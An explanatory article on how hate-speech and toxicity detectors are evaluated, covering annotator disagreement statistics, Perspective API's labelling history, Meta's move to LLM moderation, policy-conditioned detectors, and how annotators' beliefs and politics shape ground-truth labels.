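# Whose judgments should ground evaluations of hate-speech detection systems

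## How hate-speech detectors are tested

Hate speech is speech that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation, though definitions differ between laws, companies and researchers. Social media platforms and news sites receive far more posts than their staff can read, so many use a detector, an AI system that classifies content as hateful or not, or gives it a score. Some detectors look instead for toxicity, a broader label for rude, disrespectful or harmful language, whether or not it targets a group.

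A hate-speech detector can miss abuse, leaving it visible to the people it attacks, or wrongly flag a post, which can take down a joke, a news report or a complaint about racism. To measure how often a detector errs, testers need posts for which they already have the right answers. People supply those answers, and they disagree about what is hateful.

### From a pile of posts to a score

A test starts with a sample of content. Testers might draw posts at random from a platform, but hateful posts are usually rare, so a random sample may contain only a handful. Many testers therefore search for slurs or take posts that users have reported. This gives them more hateful posts, but it also changes what they are testing. For example, a sample full of slurs shows little about how a detector handles hate speech that contains no slurs.

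Next, annotators (people who label content for training or testing a detector) mark each post as hateful or not. Several annotators usually label the same post, and testers then combine their labels into one, a step called aggregation, most often by majority vote. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, it counts as hateful, and the result does not record the third annotator's disagreement. The combined labels become the ground truth, the set of labels that testers treat as correct when they score a detector.

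Finally the testers run the detector on the same posts and compare. A false positive is a post that the detector flags although the ground truth has it as not hateful. A false negative is a post that the ground truth has as hateful and the detector misses. Suppose the sample holds 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful by the ground truth, and the detector flags 120 posts, including 80 of those 100. It has made 40 false positives and 20 false negatives. Testers usually report some of these figures:

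- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful by the ground truth: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the detector flags: 40 of 900, or about 4%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73. It is low whenever either of the two is low.

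Many detectors give each post a score between 0 and 1, and the user picks the threshold above which a post is flagged. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives, so a precision figure means little without the recall at the same threshold.

All of these numbers depend on the labels. Suppose a different group of annotators labels the same 1,000 posts, and their majority agrees with the earlier ground truth except on 30 of the 40 false positives, which they call hateful. Precision then rises from 67% to 92% and recall from 80% to 85%, although the detector has not changed.

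Published results also depend on whose judgments are used. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that an Instagram classifier flagged only 27% of the comments that a majority of the study's participants rated as toxic. This recall figure treats the majority's judgment as the ground truth, so different participants could have produced a different figure.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

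Testers commonly report how far their annotators agreed, as a sign of how much trust the labels deserve. The plainest measure is the percentage of posts on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that two people who label at random will also agree on many posts, especially if both rarely use the label "hateful". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

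Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Take 100 posts and two annotators, A and B:

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A: not hateful | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 20 + 60 = 80 of the 100 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each flagged posts at random but at their own actual rate. A flags 35% of posts and B flags 25%, so both would flag a post with probability 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, and both would pass it with probability 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.575. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.225 / 0.425, or about 0.53, which means that the annotators' agreement is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

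Kappa is sensitive to how common the hateful label is, which matters because that label is often rare. If A and B had agreed on 2 hateful posts and 90 harmless ones, and each had flagged 4 posts that the other did not, their raw agreement would be 92%, compared with 80% in the table. Kappa would be only 0.29, because two people who each flag 6 posts in 100 would agree on most posts by chance.

Cohen's kappa compares two people who have labelled the same posts. Large labelling projects rarely use that setup, and hundreds of annotators may each label a few dozen posts, with little overlap between any two. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales. On a graded scale, it can count a gap between "not toxic" and "very toxic" as a larger disagreement than a gap between neighbouring grades. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the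 disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the posts. On the 100 posts in the table, alpha is also about 0.53.

A tester cannot tell from either statistic why people disagree. A may have been tired and carelessly flagged the 15 posts that B did not, or all 15 may use a coded insult that has been used against A but that B has never encountered. The table, the kappa and the alpha are identical in the two cases, yet a tester ought to discard A's labels in the first and might want to give them extra weight in the second.

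*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces such disagreement to the text (an ambiguous or truncated post), the task (vague instructions, a confusing scale) and the annotator. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which follows a pattern that a model could learn. Random variation is substantial. In work by Abercrombie and colleagues cited in the survey, individual annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of the disagreement between two annotators is therefore of the same kind as one annotator's inconsistency. Even this inconsistency is weak evidence of carelessness, since a conscientious person can waver over a borderline post. Testers learn more by having people label some posts twice, and by checking whether flags raised by only one annotator cluster on particular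 topics or come from particular people.

Majority vote works well against slips. If three annotators each slip on 10% of posts, independently of one another, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But when annotators differ systematically in their views, the vote only records which view more of them held. Recruiting more annotators from the same pool makes the result more stable but no fairer. Xu and Jurgens point out that the outvoted annotators may be the real experts. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, because ten annotators who all miss a coded insult will still agree with one another.

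### How far one set of labels can spread: Perspective API

The labels used to develop a detector can affect the work of people who never see them. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. Software sends it a short text, and it returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. At its peak, the API processed 500 million requests a day.

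Rieder and Skop reconstructed how Jigsaw obtained the labels for the main toxicity model. Workers on Crowdflower, a website for small paid tasks, rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The comments included discussions between Wikipedia editors. At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the surrounding conversation, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label.

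It is much less clear who these people were. Jigsaw later published individual labels from almost 9,000 annotators (VentureBeat, *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*), but *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the demographics of Perspective's annotators were not documented. Outsiders could therefore measure a bias, such as the detector's over-flagging of African American English, but could not tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

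The annotators' instructions did not match the definition that Jigsaw gave to users. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. The instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, required only one of these conditions. A comment was toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or stop sharing their views. A rude remark between friends that would drive nobody away was therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the published definition. As a result, the model learned from labels for a wider category than the one described to its users.

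The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw described them as the likelihood that a reader would find a comment toxic, so a score of 0.9 suggests that about nine in ten readers would object. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only half of the participants agreed that content was toxic when Perspective rated it 90% likely to be. A partial explanation, from Hartmann and colleagues, is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary conversation.

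Researchers relied on Perspective anyway. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 83 of them, it was a baseline, meaning a detector to test or to compare others with. Another 50 used it to measure online discussion for social science, 29 to filter text before training language models (AI systems that generate text), and 61 to evaluate such models. The remaining 18 were critiques. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a check with a language model gave the same type of use in about 80% of cases, so the overall count is more certain than the count in each category.

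These uses could feed one another. Suppose Perspective overrates some harmless phrase:

1. A company filters its training text with Perspective, and its language model sees less of the phrase.
2. A researcher uses Perspective's scores as labels, and a new detector learns that the phrase is toxic.
3. A tester takes Perspective's scores as ground truth, and the new detector earns credit for flagging the phrase.

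No one looks at the phrase again at any point in this chain. Hartmann and colleagues document every step, including filtering at Google and DeepMind and two widely used tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, that relied on Perspective's scores. They did not measure how much error the chain adds in total, and they acknowledge that this part of their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search.

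Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and gave users no way to stay on an old version, so the scores changed. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring with the updated Perspective also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM's toxicity test.

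Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it will not directly help users move to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will preserve the outputs but not the model. Jigsaw's labels will also continue to have an influence through Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, which was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions and therefore reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

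### Testing the systems that come next

Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently performed better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these systems use large language models. The announcement gave early results for scams, impersonation, account takeovers and sexual solicitation, but no figures for hate speech, where the right answer is harder to settle than it is for scams such as fake shop websites.

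*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had replaced half of all human review requests by June, and that Meta planned to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The models had learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes testing against the decisions of the company's "most experienced reviewers". Those reviewers apply Meta's written policies, which limit personal judgment but do not eliminate it. If a group of reviewers shares a blind spot, a model that learns from their decisions can acquire it, and a test against similar decisions will not expose it.

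Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recounts that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's moderation systems often misread nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Meta replied in November that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Meta's average and the employees' examples could both be accurate, since an average can improve while results for one language or community get worse.

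The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had welcomed the March plan for its potential to reduce wrongful removals and spare human reviewers some distressing work. It also warned of bias and of trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and called for independent oversight. On 1 October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invited public comments for a report to the whole industry, including recommended ways to test and audit these systems. Any test needs a ground truth, and for hate speech that means choosing between people who read the same post and disagree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) states that on what counts as hateful, "there is no single objective truth". When a company reports that its detector is correct nine times in ten, the figure has no clear meaning unless readers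 know whose judgments were used as the standard.

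## Deciding what a label should record

Two annotators can both label a post "hateful" and mean different things. One may be reporting their own view, while the other may be applying a standard someone else wrote, whether or not they agree with it. Paul Röttger and three colleagues call the first approach descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*.

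To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Only the question and the guidance varied:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
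| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators. With a kappa of 0.20, agreement of 73.9% is only modestly better than the roughly 67% expected by chance.

The control group's results matter most to anyone designing a test. Its members had a definition of hate speech and a question worded like a rule, yet they agreed no more than the people who reported their feelings. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little instruction fall back on their own views. A team that supplies a one-sentence definition may therefore collect mostly opinions while believing that its annotators are applying a rule.

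The rise to 0.78 shows that detailed guidelines can lead twenty people to label alike, but different guidelines that were just as detailed might have produced the same agreement on different labels.

A company that wants to know whether its detector enforces company policy needs prescriptive labels. A researcher who wants to know how users would react to a post, or how groups of users differ, needs descriptive ones. Descriptive annotation is a kind of survey, so it needs a defined population and enough respondents, which can mean dozens or even hundreds of people per post. Sap and colleagues collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators for only 15 posts. With prescriptive annotation, much of the work is writing the rules and training people to use them. The Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

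Labels are hard to interpret when a project never states whether annotators should apply a definition or give their own opinions. Suppose a platform tests its detector on posts labelled by annotators who were given only a short definition, and the detector scores badly. The detector may be misapplying the platform's policy, or the annotators may have used a different standard. A social scientist could not safely treat the same labels as public opinion either, because some annotators were probably trying to follow the definition. Perspective API had a related problem because its instructions to annotators differed from its published definition.

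### What a split vote means

Suppose a post calls the supporters of a political party vermin, and three of five annotators label it hateful. In a prescriptive project, someone checks the guidelines. If the guidelines list the protected characteristics and omit political affiliation, the three annotators made a mistake, even though they were the majority. If the guidelines are unclear, the project should add a rule and have the post relabelled. Either way, the project tries to remove the disagreement, and it treats a low kappa as a warning that the labelling or the guidelines may be poor.

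In a descriptive project, the fact that three of five people found the post hateful is itself a result. A low kappa mainly shows that people differ on the subject, and replacing the five answers with a single "hateful" label discards the differences the project set out to collect. Annotators can still misread a post or click the wrong button, but those mistakes are harder to find because no rule defines a correct answer to compare them with.

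### Who writes the policy

Under a written policy, annotators are supposed to set their own opinions aside, so in practice the people who write the policy decide what counts as hate speech. Whether they deserve that authority is a separate question. Outsiders can at least read a published policy and object to it, which they cannot do with an annotator's private threshold. But the policy's writers can change it at any time, and that changes which labels are correct.

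Meta did this on 7 January 2025. It renamed its "hate speech" section "hateful conduct" and added explicit permissions, including one for "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Users could now call gay people mentally ill, although Holocaust denial and various slurs remained banned (Fortune, 2025). Meta also dropped a ban on statements that a protected group does not or should not exist (CNN, 2025). The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) found that the hate-speech changes would apply worldwide and immediately.

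The policy change could lower the scores of the detector from the earlier example, which flagged 120 of 1,000 posts, including 80 of the 100 that were hateful by the ground truth. If 15 of those 80 posts call gay people mentally ill and break no other rule, they are not violations under the new policy, and the detector has now caught 65 of 85 hateful posts. Its precision falls from 67% to 54% and its recall from 80% to 76%. A descriptive ground truth would have stayed the same, because annotators who found these posts hateful on 6 January had no reason to change their minds on the 7th. Prescriptive labels therefore need a record of which version of the policy they follow.

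Outsiders may not have the full policy. The Independent noted that Meta's public document only summarises the rules its moderators enforce, which are far more detailed and usually secret. The public text is also easy to misread. *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards* (Sharma, 2025) listed the comparison of Black people to farm equipment among those deleted from the banned comparisons, but The Independent found that Meta had put it back under another bullet point. A tester who relied on the deletion alone would have mislabelled posts that make this comparison.

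Even people who have the rules can disagree about how to apply them. In September 2026 the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* dealt with an apparently AI-generated video in which a Scottish councillor appears to say that refugees are welcome even if they rape women. Meta left the video up, arguing that it accused only some refugees of crimes. A majority of the Board held that it accused refugees as a whole and therefore broke the hateful-conduct rules. A minority thought its target was the politician's supposed views. A prescriptive test would need a single label for the video, although all three positions apply the same policy. The Board's ruling settles what Meta must do with the video, but annotators who had taken the minority's view before the ruling would not have been careless.

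### The law as a standard

Legislation is another written standard, with the advantage that no company can change it at will. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) based their labels on a European Union law, Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA. It requires member states to punish "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against a group, or a member of one, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin.

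Zufall and colleagues turned the law into two main questions, whether a post refers to a protected group or one of its members and whether it incites hatred or violence against them. A post is punishable only if both answers are yes. The list of protected groups is narrower than many readers would expect and does not include women, or refugees in general. Member states may go further, as Germany does by protecting "sections of the population". The law also leaves the meaning of inciting hatred to national courts, so the researchers took a definition from German case law.

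The first test of the method used made-up German posts, because the public prosecutors who supplied the expert labels would have had to open an investigation into any real post they judged punishable. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another. Untrained people who had only the legal text agreed very little, but did better when they answered a series of simpler questions.

The researchers then assembled 1,000 German posts. Two untrained annotators labelled them, and a lawyer labelled 101 as a check. Across the three pairs of annotators, kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 for whether a post targeted any listed group, and from 0.56 to 0.74 for whether it incited violence. For inciting hatred, kappa was 0.11 between the two untrained annotators, and 0.39 and 0.00 between each of them and the lawyer. Only about 39 of the 1,000 posts were punishable, and such rarity lowers kappa. Even so, the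 higher agreement on violence than on hatred suggests that much of the disagreement came from the vagueness of the word "hatred".

The legal standard also excludes most of what people would call abuse. Of 425 tweets that an earlier project had labelled abusive or insulting, only 0.9% were punishable. A detector that performs well on general hate speech could therefore flag many lawful posts if a platform used it to find illegal ones.

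Breaking the decision into parts also lets others use the labels under different laws. For this reason, Zufall and colleagues recorded which group each post attacked even when EU law did not protect that group. If a legislature added women to the list of protected groups, a tester could recalculate many of the verdicts from the stored answers. If annotators had recorded only "punishable" or "not punishable", they would have to label the posts again.

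### Detectors that read the policy

A traditional detector infers a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. Some newer detectors take the written policy as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one that receives a policy and a piece of content, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. A platform can edit the policy and run the same model again. ShieldGemma, which *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines, also takes a written policy and returns the probability of a violation. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a smaller model trained on contradictory examples, which are meant to make it interpret the policy it is given instead of memorising one.

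These detectors still depend on human judgments. OpenAI developed the approach with an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding matches with the correct judgments of human experts. Testing also requires a ground truth. In the main test in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the "golden set" labels for every policy. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

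This is a harsh way to score, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies there were or who set the golden labels, so readers cannot work out the accuracy on any one policy or whose reading of the policies the score represents. On ToxicChat, a public test set, OpenAI supplied a short prompt adapted from its own policies, but the ground truth came from other people's labels, so some of the apparent errors may be differences between the two standards. OpenAI also reports that detectors trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform one that is given the policy.

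A detector might also take a policy as input without really using it, and an ordinary accuracy score can hide this. If two policies require different verdicts on 10% of posts, a detector that applies the first perfectly and ignores the second would score 100% on one and 90% on the other. It would never get both verdicts right on the posts where the policies differ. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, therefore scored models separately on such posts. The models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often gave the same verdict when one rule concerned harmful intent and the other concerned usable instructions for causing harm. The researchers set the correct verdicts by applying thresholds to another model's scores, which they checked against human judgments on a sample, so the error rates are approximate.

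Other tests measure whether a model follows a policy that conflicts with its default verdicts. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two small open models to remove or allow posts without giving them a policy. They then supplied either a permissive or a restrictive hate-speech policy and looked at the posts where they expected it to reverse the model's first verdict. The models changed their verdicts on 48% to 73% of these posts. These figures probably understate how well the models followed the policies, because the researchers counted every post a model had first removed as a conflict with the permissive policy. That policy still banned explicit dehumanisation, so some of the unchanged verdicts were correct.

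Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 models under rules for four imaginary sites. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping-review rules, which banned all insults, but 0.51 under the esports-chat rules, which allowed most of them. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive-sounding words even where the rules permit them. Part of the drop could simply come from having fewer violations to find, which tends to lower precision. Insults were the most common violation in the sample, so fewer posts broke the esports rules.

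More detailed policies seem to help. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on posts from Bluesky, a social network whose published policy is about 3,000 words long, compared with some 26,000 for Meta's. Adding detailed rules to a bare list of labels roughly halved how often models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60, while Bluesky's own moderation reached 0.22, but this comparison rests on the 2.7% of posts, about 27, that were violations. Llama Guard, a model specialised for safety checks, scored 0.14, and even with the full policy it still scored below the general model it was built from.

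Labelling posts "according to the policy" can involve many judgments, as the ground truth in this study shows. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers gave the models rules from Hive, a company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled their disagreements. The models also read the rules differently. On some posts, one model cited the definition of "rude" and flagged the post, while another cited the exceptions and did not flag it.

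### Hateful or merely offensive

The choice of categories also affects how much disagreement a project finds. In HateXplain, a widely used collection of 20,148 posts, three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined their disagreements in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. In the test set, 950 posts had at least one dissenter. On 405 of these (42.6%), the annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

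Merging the two harmful categories into "toxic" removes all 405 disagreements, while merging "offensive" with "normal" to isolate hate speech leaves them all in place. At least one annotator labeled each of the other 545 contested posts "normal", so the distinction between hateful and offensive accounts for a large part of the disagreement but less than half.

HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their label, which helps to check whether they disagreed because they misread the posts. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights as the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. Among pairs who chose different labels on the 405 posts, 58.2% had an overlap above one half, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference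 small enough to be chance. The annotators apparently noticed the same things but applied different thresholds. The evidence is not conclusive, because even an inattentive annotator might highlight a slur. The researchers also acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences in threshold from noise.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three detectors. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels, which record the share of annotators choosing each option. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to classify a post. All three were right on 80% to 83% of the posts on which annotators agreed, but on only 55% to 58% of the contested ones. They conclude that the remedy has to come earlier, during labelling.

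The experiment cannot support that much, because accuracy on contested posts still meant matching the majority label. If two annotators chose "offensive" and one chose "hate speech", a detector that answered "hate speech" counted as wrong, even if it had learned the third annotator's view well. The annotators themselves match the majority on such a post only two times in three, or 67%, which makes an accuracy of 58% look less poor. The test was least suited to the third detector, which was built to learn individual views but had to average them into one answer. The results show that none of the methods made the majority's choice easier to predict on contested posts. Testing whether any of them better represents the range of opinion would require a different score.

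### Measuring severity on a scale

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale, such as 1 to 5. A scale lets annotators record that a post is worse than rude without deciding whether it counts as hateful. Annotators still differ in strictness, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Researchers can try to estimate those differences with a statistical model and correct for them.

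Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, did this with 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and 11,143 annotators in the United States. Their scale runs from support for genocide at the top, through violence, dehumanisation, hostility and bias, to neutral speech, and then on to replies that oppose hate speech and messages of support for a group. Annotators did not place comments on it directly. They answered ten narrower questions, on matters such as insult, respect, violence and genocide, and the model combined the answers into one score. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners of differing severity mark different candidates. Its formula is:

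ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that an annotator gives a comment answer k on one of the questions, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the answer one step less hateful.
- θ is the hatefulness of the comment, which is the score the researchers want.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. It should be higher for a question about genocide than for one about insults, because a comment has to be more extreme to earn a high answer.
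- α is the annotator's strictness, meaning how much it takes before that person gives the more hateful answer.
- τₖ is the additional difficulty of the step from answer k−1 to answer k.

If a yes-or-no question has δ and τ at 0 and a comment has θ at 1, the right-hand side is 2 for an annotator with α at −1, which corresponds to an 88% chance of a "yes". For an annotator with α at 1, it is 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance. If the first says yes and the second says no, their different α values can explain the disagreement without treating either answer as an error. Kennedy and colleagues therefore allow annotators to disagree but need each one to be consistent, so that one number can describe that person's strictness.

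The calculation works only if annotators label some of the same comments. If one annotator saw only vicious comments and another only mild ones, nobody could tell whether their labels differed because of their strictness or because of the comments. Each annotator therefore labelled 20 comments that other people also saw, plus six from a shared reference set, and both groups ranged from supportive to extreme.

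The model's main weakness is that it gives each annotator a single α, which treats them as equally strict about every comment. A uniform correction cannot account for someone who is quick to recognise antisemitism but slow to recognise misogyny, or someone who knows a coded insult that the other annotators have never met. The scores also remain relative to the people who supplied the labels, here paid workers from one American website.

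A platform that removes posts still has to choose a cut-off on the scale, but it can do so after the annotators have finished. A tester can report how a detector performs at several cut-offs, so the evaluation can easily be adjusted if a policy becomes stricter or more lenient across the board. Meta's 2025 policy rewrite instead permitted one particular accusation against particular groups while keeping other bans in place. No single cut-off can reproduce that change, so a tester would also need labels for what each post alleges and about whom.

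## How labels differ by identity, country and political outlook

Correcting for annotators' strictness, as the severity scale does, works if they agree on which posts are worse and differ only in how bad a post must be before they object. But if one group finds post A worse than post B and another finds the opposite, the tester's choice of annotators determines which posts a detector gets credit for catching. There is evidence for both kinds of difference.

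### Beliefs about race, speech and tradition

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran two US studies for *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Five were in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English common among African Americans but not exclusive to them, and contained no swearing or prejudice. The other five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, were vulgar but attacked nobody. Because each post belonged to only one category, the researchers could separate reactions to dialect from reactions to swearing.

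Annotators rated how offensive and how racist they found each post. They then answered questions that measured seven attitudes, and stated their political leaning. The table shows how each attitude and political leaning correlated with the ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none. A dash means the researchers found no significant relationship.

| Attitude | A high scorer... | Anti-Black posts, offensive | AAE posts, racist | Vulgar posts, offensive |
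|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | denies that discrimination persists, or resents minorities' gains | −0.51 | 0.09 | – |
| Free offensive speech | wants offensive speech left unrestricted | −0.39 | – | – |
| Harm of hate speech | thinks offensive language harms minorities | 0.45 | – | – |
| Empathy | takes other people's perspective | 0.29 | – | – |
| Altruism | values social justice and equality | 0.38 | – | – |
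| Traditionalism | values obedience, self-restraint and custom | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | believes in correct English and dislikes mistakes | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |
| Political leaning | is conservative | −0.37 | 0.08 (just short of significance) | 0.17 |

Annotators' racist beliefs correlated strongly, by the standards of this research, with how offensive they found anti-Black posts. The correlation with how racist they found the posts was stronger still (−0.57), so the scale of racist beliefs accounts for about a third of the variation in those ratings. Annotators' race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ significantly.

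The results for posts in African American English (AAE) are much weaker. Annotators' racist beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings of how racist these posts were, and no attitude was related to their ratings of how offensive the posts were.

The second study was closer to an ordinary labelling project, with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs also tended to find AAE posts more offensive, but the result fell just short of significance, and they did not rate the posts as significantly more racist. Sap and colleagues conclude that the same beliefs lead people to under-report anti-Black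 posts, for which the evidence is solid, and to over-report AAE, for which it is suggestive.

Swearing may explain part of the AAE result. AAE posts in the second study could contain swearwords and slurs, and the first study found that conservatives and traditionalists object more to vulgar language. When the AAE posts contained no vulgarity, these annotators did not find them more offensive than other annotators did. Racism ratings also differed especially widely by political outlook on AAE posts containing a reclaimed slur, which members of the group it once insulted use in a non-hateful sense.

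### Why this is more than strictness

In the first study, annotators who scored high on traditionalism rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than other annotators did, and the vulgar posts as more offensive. This is the clearest sign that annotators differ in more than strictness, because a generally lenient annotator would have rated both kinds of post as less offensive.

Suppose annotator A rates a politely worded racist post 2 and a complaint full of swearing 4, while annotator B reverses the two ratings. If the tester counts ratings of 3 or more as toxic, only the complaint is labelled toxic under A's ratings, and only the racist post under B's. No other cut-off applied to A's ratings would reproduce B's labels, because the racist post counts as toxic only if the cut-off is low enough to include the complaint too. A detector that reacts to swearwords and misses polite racism would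 therefore do well when tested against A's labels and badly against B's.

Sap and colleagues made a small comparison of Perspective's scores with the racism ratings of different groups of annotators. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who were above average on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the rest. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and neither correlation is high. On posts in African American English, the scores matched the ratings of language purists better than those of other annotators.

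The correlations for anti-Black posts may not hold for slurs and threats. In one of the 15 posts, the writer asks why there is no white history month, and in another, the writer says they get no government benefits for being white. The racist-beliefs scale includes the statement that minorities have gained more than they deserve. Someone who agrees with it probably has some sympathy with those posts, and people seldom find their own opinions offensive. Racist beliefs also had a correlation of 0.70 with conservative politics and −0.71 with the view that hate speech is harmful, so it is hard to tell which attitude explains the differences in ratings.

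### Where political opponents agree

Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, reached a more reassuring result when they asked Americans which hate speech should be censored on social media. A nationally representative sample of 3,357 people made 12 decisions each, for a total of 40,284. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of each case and work out from people's choices how much each feature matters. The features included the target of the speech, its source and its severity.

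Democrats supported more censorship than Republicans, but the two parties broadly agreed on which kinds of hate speech most deserved it. Democrats overestimated how willing Republicans were to censor speech against white people, and Republicans underestimated how willing Democrats were to censor it.

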